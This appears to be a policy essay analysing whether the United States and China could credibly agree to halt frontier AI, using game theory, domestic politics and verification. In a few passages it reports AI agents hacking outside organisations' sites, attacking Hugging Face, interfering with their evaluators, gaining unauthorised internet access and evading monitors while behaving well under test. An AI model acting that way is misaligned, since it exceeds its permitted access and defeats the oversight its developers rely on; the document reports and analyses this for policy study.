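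The threat to accelerate after a breach passes Selten's test if racing is the best reply to a racing rival, as Abraham and colleagues assume. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the clear leader's threat would sometimes fail the test because the leader would do better to stay paused.

Governments might hesitate to adopt permanent retaliation even where the threat is credible. After a breach, both states would be better off forgiving it and returning to restraint, and a state that expects forgiveness has less to fear from cheating. Mistakes would also be very damaging. If each year brought a 5 per cent chance of a convincing false alarm, the agreement would have a 40 per cent chance of collapsing within ten years even if nobody cheated. The states could instead agree to race for a limited period and then return to restraint, which would reduce the damage from a false alarm but also weaken the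 deterrent.

### When one state expects to become stronger

The analysis so far has assumed that the two states stay equally strong until one of them wins. Fearon's article is best known for a problem that arises when their relative strength changes. War destroys things both sides value, so there should always be some peaceful settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach it. They may hide or exaggerate their strength to get better terms, or they may be unable to commit to a settlement that both want.

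Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and wars over territory that is itself a source of military strength. It has four premises:

1. The parties cannot bind themselves to a future division of whatever is in dispute.
2. Each can use force now to secure an expected share of it.
3. Using force destroys some of it.
4. The balance of power changes over time.

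Bargaining can break down when power shifts quickly and by a large amount. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 a year. Each would have an even chance of winning a war today, but from next year one of them would have an 80 per cent chance. War would permanently destroy a fifth of the value, so if they fight now, each can expect half of the remaining 80, or 40 a year. An equal split would give each of them 50, so both would prefer that to war.

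The rising state will not want an equal split for long. From next year it could expect 64 a year from a war, so it would accept no less in a settlement, which leaves 36 for the declining state. The rising state could offer all 100 in the first year as compensation. That would make the declining state 60 better off than fighting in the first year, but 4 worse off in every later year. If the declining state gives enough weight to payoffs more than fifteen years away, it will attack now.

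For very patient states, Powell's condition for war is simple. Let s be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d the fraction of the value that war destroys. The declining state attacks if

s(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute, the declining state attacks when the rising state's chance of winning will increase by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, the increase would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible, so no shift in power makes the attack worthwhile.

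Neither state has to be greedy or misinformed for this to happen. In Fearon's account, each understands the other's motives perfectly, and the declining state does not expect its rival to attack it later. It fears the peace terms it would have to accept. Before 1914, for example, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise moderation in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making, since a stronger Russia would have had every reason to press its claims. (He does not think this fear produced the First World War by itself.)

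One remedy is for the rising state to transfer or limit the sources of its new strength so that it cannot exploit them. European powers sometimes did something similar when they let their rivals gain territory as compensation.

*Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War*, a post on LessWrong, argues that both causes of war Fearon identifies, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. A state about to develop it would be the rising power in Powell's example, but its strength could grow far more and far faster than Russia's.

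### Whether breakout would be too easy

Aschenbrenner's objection that breakout would be too easy combines the gunslingers' problem with a rapid shift in power. He argues that a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to worry about its safety will also see that economic and military dominance is at stake, so a treaty between closely matched rivals would be very unstable.

Aschenbrenner contrasts this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s. Each superpower still had thousands of warheads, so one that secretly built more could not escape retaliation. An agreement to keep no warheads would have been less stable, since even a small secret programme could have given one side an overwhelming advantage. On this view, a halt just short of superintelligence would resemble the agreement to keep no warheads.

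The argument depends heavily on how quickly a small lead would grow. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, describes how a lead might grow once AI systems can do AI research. Each improvement would help to produce the next, so a group with a modest lead could pull far ahead of its rivals and then interfere with their projects. If this is right, the honest state might discover the breach too late for retaliation to work. If progress is slower, a state several months behind can resume its own programme and catch up, and the ordinary logic of repeated games applies again.

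A rapid takeoff would help a state that cheated only if that state could control the resulting AI. A state that thought it would probably lose control might therefore be less tempted to cheat than Aschenbrenner expects, although it could still fear that a more confident rival would.

Aschenbrenner must also assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, as he claims in his chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. Fearon himself doubts this in a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, he argues, a state would need either to destroy the rival's weapons in a single strike or to block almost all of them, and AGI is unlikely to make it confident of doing either. In a disarming strike, thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed against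 submarines, mobile launchers and decoys, and nobody could rehearse it realistically. A state facing a near-perfect missile shield could instead smuggle nuclear devices into its enemy's territory.

Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, even enormous economic growth from AGI would not allow one nuclear power to conquer another. Powell's formula also supports Fearon's scepticism about war, because a full nuclear exchange could easily destroy more than half of what the two states were fighting over.

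Fearon's argument about conquest is persuasive, but it may not be enough to predict what governments will do. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that leaders' beliefs matter more for stability than the actual rate of AI progress. A leader who wrongly believed a rival was about to neutralize their own country's nuclear deterrent would have the same reason to break an agreement, or to attack, as one who was right.

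### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

Instead of an early treaty, Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States secure a clear lead and then offer its rivals a deal, including a guarantee not to interfere in their affairs. The rivals would have to believe that guarantee, which is the problem Patell and Guest study. They call their strategy "restraint" and hope it would reduce the risk of a preventive war. Unlike in a halt, the United States would still build the powerful AI. They note that a state could also avoid the problem by not developing superintelligence at all.

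Penalties that would deter the United States from breaking a shutdown commitment today might seem trivial if AI made the country far richer and stronger. Even if its present leaders are sincere, their aims could change as dominance came within reach, or voters could replace them.

In one formal model, a government that may be restrained or aggressive sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the government gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. The government cannot show that it is restrained by spending money up front, because an aggressive government gains even more from avoiding an attack and would spend the same amount. Unavoidable later costs fail for the same reason. A penalty for breaking the promise can work, but only if it is at least as large as the gain from exploiting the advantage.

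Reputation alone is unlikely to provide such a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to. Patell and Guest suggest strengthening a public pledge with measures that need no new technology. Congress could take more control over first strikes and covert action. The Defense Department could accept closer oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI systems should behave.

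Their more speculative proposals would impose larger costs or remove the option of attacking:

- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The chips would have to be valuable enough to matter, and a much stronger United States might simply take them back.
- It could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would need to know that these weapons made up most of its arsenal and that nobody could trick them into detecting an attack that had not happened.
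- It could arrange for important military or financial systems to lock automatically after an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a partial precedent, in which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

A foreclosure guarantee would go further, for example by ensuring that American AI systems could not or would not help to plan one. Developers cannot yet make their systems refuse requests reliably, and rivals would also have to rule out hidden systems without the same limits. Even a compliant system might make scientific discoveries that the military could turn into weapons, or help to build a successor without those limits.

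A promise of restraint is hardest to make credible when rivals are sure that the United States alone will gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it against them. Patell and Guest think this would be difficult even with many overlapping measures and major technical advances. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it against them. Rivals might also expect any advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise would only have to hold until they caught up.

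Their model can show how much these doubts might help. A rival refrains from preventive war if the probability of a later attack on its survival is no greater than the cost of war now divided by the cost of that attack. If the attack would be 20 times as costly as war now, the limit is 5 per cent. A rival certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage will therefore refrain only if it believes the chance of the United States using it is at most 5 per cent. A rival that sees a 15 per cent chance of the United States gaining that advantage can tolerate a 33 per cent chance that the United States would then use it.

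Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon, regards uncertainty as the main danger. She expects a long period in which neither side knows how far the other has got, and warns that governments could seriously miscalculate during it. Her view conflicts less with Patell and Guest's model than it seems to, because in that model a low estimate of the danger helps whether or not it is well founded. A rival that knows little about American progress might make a low estimate, but it might also assume the worst.

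## How commercial and political competition affects the promise

The models so far treat each state as a single player with one set of payoffs. In practice, a president who promised to halt AI development would rely on companies to stop training, on ministries to check that they had stopped, and on armed forces to give up systems they might already be using. Most of them would gain from continuing. A company that stops can lose customers and investors to one that doesn't, and a military command that has built its plans around an AI system will be reluctant to switch it off. A rival therefore has to judge both whether a government wants to keep its promise and whether it could.

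### Bargaining abroad and at home

In a 1988 article, the political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game, in which a negotiator bargains both with a foreign government and with the domestic groups whose consent or cooperation an agreement needs. He called the set of agreements those groups would accept a "win-set". Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

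Suppose the United States and China are negotiating the length of a pause. Chinese officials will not open their data centres to inspectors unless the United States pauses for at least six months, while American companies and their allies in Congress will accept up to twelve. The two sides can then agree on any length from six to twelve months. If lobbying cuts the American limit to four months, they cannot agree, even if both presidents want to. If it cuts the limit only to eight, they still can, and the American negotiator can truthfully refuse anything longer because Congress would reject it. Moderate opposition at home can therefore improve a negotiator's terms, which also gives negotiators a reason to exaggerate it.

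Putnam used the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a government breaks its word because it cannot get its own side to go along, rather than because it gains by cheating. For example, Woodrow Wilson helped negotiate the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, but the US Senate refused to approve it. Selten's test does not detect this kind of failure, because a government may be unable to keep its word even when doing so is rational.

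The obstacles that make a promise hard to give can also make it hard to withdraw. If Congress wrote a pause into law, a president who wanted to resume development would need Congress to repeal it, and companies that trained models in the meantime would risk penalties. An agency set up to run inspections would have staff and a budget that depended on the pause. Leaders can also promise in public, so that breaking the promise embarrasses them. Fearon argued in 1994 that democratic leaders can do this more convincingly than autocrats because voters can remove them. But Patell and Guest point out that voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary.

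A promise that rests on one leader's decision is easier to make and to abandon. President Obama joined the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty, and President Trump left it in 2018. Even Senate approval is not a complete safeguard, since President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate.

### Who would carry out a halt

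Neither government has an obvious agency to run a shutdown. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies the main obstacle as an "expertise-authority gap": the officials who know most about testing AI have little power, and the powerful agencies lack the expertise. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests leading companies' models under voluntary agreements but cannot block a release. In April 2026, the White House forced out the center's new head after four days because of earlier work for Anthropic. A month later, *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) described a dispute over authority in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that a senior White House cyber official was moving too slowly.

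In China, the internet regulator, several economic ministries, the security services and the army all have a stake in AI policy, but none has clear authority to evaluate the most advanced systems. Asia Society blames this lack of clear authority for the failure of the first US-China AI talks, held in Geneva in 2024. Generalist diplomats and White House staff ran the talks, and the channel did not continue after the US administration changed.

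Beijing could probably order its companies to stop. But if no Chinese agency can tell whether a company has obeyed, China's leaders might sincerely assure Washington that a halt was complete when it was not.

The US government has shown it can restrain AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. These measures limited the use of finished models but did not stop anyone from training new ones. Company objections have also prevailed. According to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026), the administration reportedly considered action against Chinese models that anyone can download, but had taken none by September, after strong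 objections from American technology companies.

### From the Beijing summit to the slowdown proposal

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start new intergovernmental talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Beijing announced the talks as a formal outcome of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. Bessent, who took charge of the American side, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. This is a narrower purpose than slowing AI development. Bessent also called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, and said China wanted to talk because of that lead.

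In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI developers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that once AI systems automate AI research, progress may outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask for a pause. They also observed that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

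More employees signed later, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The letter is good evidence that the companies' leaders want the option of slowing down together, but weaker evidence that they would accept any particular limit, since it proposed none.

Around the start of September, China's state broadcaster, China Central Television, published a post that many observers took to be Beijing's conditions for the coming talks. According to a translation quoted by the Center for American Progress, the post said the two sides should first distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". It also said the United States should prove that any rules bind its own companies, Anthropic above all, before asking China to restrict the release of models. The post raised the possibility of jointly testing, and perhaps regulating, capabilities that could cause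 serious harm.

These conditions come from a broadcaster's post, not a government offer, and they concern rules for dangerous models rather than a halt. The Center for American Progress thinks the demand about American companies has mostly been met, citing state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law on independent audits. That seems generous, because the audits do not begin until January 2028, and in September the administration was still keeping its framework for reviewing new models secret.

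Bessent gave the best-known American answer on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." At the same event, he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Eight days later, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he was open to discussing "shared risks" with China.

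In between, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies publicly backed a slowdown. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) describes their statements as new commitments. In Putnam's terms, this could have enlarged the American win-set, because a president has less to fear from companies that have already asked for restraint. But the company leaders could not commit Congress or the armed forces, and they had no authority over their Chinese competitors.

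### What the presidents agreed in September and November

After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced in a fact sheet on the night of 25 September that the United States and China would hold a regular dialogue on AI, with the next meeting by November, and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. Both governments confirmed the channel on 26 September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

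The presidents' statements differed more. Xi insisted that AI must develop under human control. Trump said during the visit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue's purpose was for the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*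 (2026).

Bessent disclosed the understanding about humans in military decisions a day later on CNBC. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement.

The incident channel is the firmest result of the year because both governments announced it, but the fact sheet is one government's summary, not a signed treaty. The military understanding rests largely on one official's spoken account. Neither president announced any agreement to pause or shut down AI. The channel could still help if one government's engineers caught their system evading its monitors, because that government could warn its rival directly.

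### What company pauses show

Companies have stopped some of their work. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked other organizations' sites. Both companies paused training of new models and largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards. Fortune (2026) attributed these pauses partly to the incidents and partly to the employees' letter. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a central system that can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

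These episodes show that a large developer can stop quickly and that its managers will sometimes do so when their own system has misbehaved, but they are weak evidence about whether a state would keep a long promise. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when the problem was fixed, and it did not have to convince a rival of anything. The September pause lasted eleven days, about 6 per cent of the six-month American lead that Scher and colleagues estimate. A one-sided pause of a year could use up the whole lead. During a long halt, investors would also have time to withdraw and engineers to leave, and a new government that had never made the promise might take office.

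Anthropic's withdrawn commitment is closer to the problem that states would face. In 2023 the company promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision in a November statement against the company, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Anthropic had written the policy itself and could rewrite it, so the commitment depended only on the company's willingness to keep it.

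But a unilateral promise is harder to keep than a mutual one because competitors may carry on developing AI, so Anthropic's decision does not show that it would break a mutual halt. The company has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", which would change its competitors' behaviour as well as its own.

American companies may find it difficult to agree among themselves to slow down, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce can break antitrust law, even with good motives. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while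 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

The threat of more suits gives the companies' lawyers a reason to discourage an agreement, even though an allegation does not prove that the companies had one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A pause required by law would probably avoid most of the difficulty, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its competitors.

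### Whether a rival's refusal justifies one's own

Bessent's remark of 8 September is an argument against a unilateral pause, but not against a mutual one, which would begin only if China stopped too. The remark could describe a real constraint, express a self-fulfilling belief, or serve as an excuse. The same is true when a Chinese official blames the United States.

| What the claim may be | What would have to be true | Evidence that would support it |
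|---|---|---|
| A real constraint | The speaker's state would stop if its rival did, but the rival will not | The rival rejects a specific offer with workable inspections, while the speaker's government pays for the means to check a halt |
| A self-fulfilling belief | Each state would stop if it expected the other to | Both predict a refusal without having asked, and small steps by one side bring steps by the other |
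| An excuse | The speaker's state would carry on whatever its rival did | Its officials avoid making an offer, or find new objections when the rival accepts their terms |

The assurance game in the second payoff table shows how such a belief can be self-fulfilling. In this game, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. Suppose China puts the chance of American restraint at 60 per cent. It would hold back, because its expected payoff is 3.6 from holding back and 3.2 from racing. If an American official declares that the United States cannot pause, and China lowers its estimate to 30 per cent, the expected payoffs become 1.8 from holding back and 2.6 from racing. China then races and the American prediction comes true, although China would have held back if the official had said nothing.

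The public record partly supports each reading. China's leaders want their country to lead the world in AI, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a powerful new model, Kimi K3, in July. Both facts make Bessent's prediction plausible, though neither shows that Beijing would refuse a mutual halt. But Bessent was predicting China's answer and did not cite an actual refusal. The Center for American Progress had urged American negotiators to ask China outright whether it was open to mechanisms for slowing development. Public accounts of the September and November meetings describe no offer of a mutual pause from either side.

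The remark also had a domestic use. Sina Finance's *美财长急了* (2026), a Chinese news item, cites analysts who thought Bessent was answering Americans who oppose building large data centres. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) similarly describes Trump's warnings about China as aimed largely at people who want to restrict data centres or slow AI. This domestic use does not make the claim false.

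Trump's own reason for resisting guardrails, preserving the American lead, is more informative because it does not depend on whether China would stop. But a mutual pause might preserve that lead by holding both countries where they are. If the administration refused such a pause, it would presumably be because it expected its lead to grow or doubted that China would comply.

Chinese scholars put much of the responsibility on Washington. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that treating China only as a rival may win consensus in the United States but leaves less room to cooperate on shared risks. This applies Putnam's point about win-sets to one side. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, is more cautious about what either country could accept, because the most sensitive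 military systems are hard to open to a rival and both verification and trust are weak. Sun recommends starting with joint risk assessment. Neither scholar claims that China would halt its programme if the United States did.

The Center for American Progress thinks the Chinese Communist Party probably believes it has China's own companies under control and worries more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model. If so, Beijing has a strong interest in American restraint but less reason to stop its own companies. Its demand that Washington regulate American companies first could then be a sensible test of good faith or a way to delay limits on Chinese ones. Whether Beijing proposed such limits once Washington had met the demand would be a clearer sign of its intentions.

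Either government could learn more by offering to stop on stated conditions. The offer would not oblige it to stop if the rival refused, but making it in public could anger companies at home and make the government look weak. Unofficial talks are a less risky place to start. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, have held 14 rounds on AI and security since 2019. Participants could ask what each government would want in return for a halt, but they could not promise that either government would get its own companies and armed forces to comply.

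## What each state can know about its rival's AI systems

A government considering a mutual halt can see little of its rival's AI programme, but it needs to know how capable the rival's system is, how dangerous it is, whether the rival is complying, and what the rival believes about the government's own side. Evidence on one of these questions may be of little use in answering the others. For example, a state could know how the rival's best public model scores on every test without knowing whether the rival has stopped training the next one.

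| Unknown | What a state knows at home | What it can learn about its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Test results for its own models, including unreleased ones | Its own tests of the rival's released models, and intelligence on the rest |
| Danger | Training records, activity logs and failed safety tests | How released models behave, incidents that affect outsiders, and what the rival chooses to disclose |
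| Compliance | Its orders, and reports from companies and ministries on whether they have obeyed | Indirect signs such as chip purchases, intelligence, and inspections if the rival allows them |
| Beliefs | What it really intends to do | Whether the rival believes it, judging from diplomacy, spying and the rival's preparations |

The middle column describes a government that can collect all of this from its own companies. Neither Washington nor Beijing yet has the authority and expertise to do so.

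### How far behind the rival is

Released models are the easiest evidence to get, and the United States has an advantage in studying them. The Center for American Progress notes that many Chinese companies let anyone download their models, while the leading American companies keep theirs closed. American engineers can therefore run and study a Chinese model on their own computers, but Chinese engineers can usually only send questions to an American company's servers and examine the answers.

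In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Epoch combines models' scores on many tests into one index, then measures how long it takes a Chinese model to match a score after an American model reaches it. Scher and colleagues similarly estimated in 2025 that China might need about six months to catch up with a paused United States, though a follower's catch-up time also depends on its chips and on how much it can copy.

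Both estimates are old for such a fast-moving field, and a comparison of released models leaves out those that companies haven't released. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Until then, a comparison of public models would have understated what the company could do. It could also understate Chinese capabilities if a Chinese company or the Chinese army were holding back a stronger model.

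A lag measured in months can also stay the same while the difference in capability grows. If American progress has doubled in speed, a seven-month lag now covers as much progress as a fourteen-month lag did before.

### What an invited evaluator could tell the public

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an estimate of how fast the American company Anthropic was improving its models. METR had far better access than a foreign government could expect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on tests, computing, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025,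 but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could not check most of its reasoning. Anthropic could remove any non-public information under the terms of the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A government hiding military work from a rival would have stronger reasons to remove such evidence.

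Anthropic's August risk report shows how much a public version can leave out. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July was low, but judged that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

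METR reports that even with full access, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain. A government may therefore be unsure how fast its own companies are advancing, let alone its rival's.

METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's own findings depended on it. Rival states could copy this rule so that each would at least know what kind of evidence was missing. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since published figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. Beijing would still have to trust evaluators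 whom an American company had let in, unless Beijing had a say in choosing them.

### Whether knowing a rival's capability lowers the risk

Better information about a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues solve their model for teams that know nobody's capability (the case covered in an earlier section), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two teams. The maximum capability, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety.

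| Enmity (e) and maximum capability (μ) | Chance of disaster, nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Both know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk of disaster is lowest when neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks to go faster, because it will probably lose if it is careful. When both teams know both capabilities, the danger comes from close races. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, its safety level is only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. At half the enmity, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.4. This is why full information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill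 matters little, as in the last row.

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck by adding a parameter called decisiveness, which measures how much a small lead in performance raises a state's chance of winning. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners gains a state little, and two states that know they are close in capability become much more careful. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly. Public information is therefore more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high, which in an example with an enmity of 0.9 means above 6. Complete ignorance is still never riskier than private information.

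They suggest that decisiveness is likely to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one. If the next generation of AI comes mainly from scaling up known methods, the United States and China could be in the dangerous case, where each learns that the other is close and cuts back on safety. If it depends on discoveries nobody can predict, learning the size of the gap is more likely to calm them.

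Too little information caused harm during the Cold War. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States built up quickly, and by 1961, when it learned of its mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But accurate information could also speed up a race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States gave its delayed satellite programme new priority and launched its first satellite four months later.

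Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it. In both models somebody always builds the technology, so neither shows that states would be safer not knowing whether a rival had stopped.

### When one state finds a fault in its own system

A government whose engineers have caught their AI system evading its monitors cannot examine the rival's system, but if the two systems are similar, the fault at home is some evidence of a fault abroad. The evidence is strong if the cause is a training method that both countries use, and weak if one company made a programming mistake. The US government accuses Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones. If that is true, the two countries' systems may be more alike than their separate origins suggest, although copying a model's answers does not necessarily copy its faults.

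When a state warns that its own AI system is faulty, its rival has not seen the discovery, and the warning, like a promise of restraint, can come from a state that only wants its competitor to stop. Suppose China thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the American system is faulty, and is certain that the United States would report a real fault. If China also thinks the United States would invent a fault half the time when its system is sound, a warning raises China's estimate only to 46 per cent. If China thinks the United States would invent one every time, the warning leaves the estimate at 30 per cent.

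Companies already face this suspicion. OpenAI's chief executive described Anthropic's presentation of Mythos as "fear-based marketing". Wagman (2026) accepts in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that it is fair to ask whether the leading companies' warnings also serve their competitive interests.

Proof that the fault is real would remove the suspicion of a ruse, but it might also reveal how advanced the sender is. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a company that can publish verified evidence of a dangerous capability. Outsiders can then protect themselves, but a competitor may infer that the company has made progress and speed up to catch it. More advanced companies lose more when this happens, so they stay silent more often. In a numerical example, 18 per cent of the advanced companies that find a danger report it, compared with 28 per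 cent of the others, and the competitor speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings, although it believes all of them.

Ding finds that voluntary warnings still make everyone safer overall if a company's only reward for reporting is a lower risk of an accident that would harm it too, since the company would otherwise keep quiet. Adding a confidential channel to the people who can reduce the danger cuts the competitor's response in the example from 61 to 8 per cent of public warnings. But this channel works because the competitor cannot see it, whereas a government proposing a mutual shutdown has to tell its rival, though it would prefer not to.

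A state sending evidence to its rival would do best to choose evidence the rival can check without trusting the sender. The incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a good candidate because Hugging Face was outside OpenAI's control and could have its own records. Wagman adds that the agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. Helen Toner of Georgetown University calls the attack the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control could look like, and the Center for American Progress proposed that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on it and take questions. Chinese experts define "loss of control" in several ways, so a detailed account of one incident might persuade them more than a general warning.

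A test that the rival can run on its own system would probably be even more persuasive. If American engineers described how they exposed the evasion, Chinese engineers could try the same method on their own system. If they also found evasion, China would expect to gain less from building alone, whatever America's motives for sharing the test. Finding no evasion would be harder to interpret, since a system that evades its monitors might also behave well when it detects a test. The Chinese engineers might also fix the fault and continue development, and the description could reveal something about how the American system works.

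The state could also signal its honesty by taking a step that would hurt it more if it were lying. Suppose a state gains 3 if its rival stops. Switching off its own system first loses it 1 if engineers must take the system offline for repairs anyway, but 5 if the system works well. A state with a faulty system gains overall by going first, while a state that invented the fault loses. This differs from the up-front spending in Patell and Guest's model, which an aggressive government was just as willing to pay. The signal fails if the rival cannot confirm that the system is off, or suspects that the sender has a better one elsewhere.

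### What a monitor's silence is worth

After both states promise to stop, each has to judge whether the other is complying, often from evidence that shows nothing wrong. That evidence is more reassuring if the monitor would usually have caught a cheat. Suppose that a state thinks there is a 20 per cent chance its rival is cheating, and that its monitor never raises a false alarm.

If a state believes there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is cheating, and its monitor catches 32 per cent of cheating with no false alarms, the chance of undetected cheating is 0.2 × 0.68, or 13.6 per cent. The chance that the rival is honest is 80 per cent. When the monitor reports nothing, the probability of cheating therefore falls from 20 per cent to 13.6/93.6, or about 14.5 per cent. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of cheating, the probability falls to 2/82, or about 2.4 per cent.

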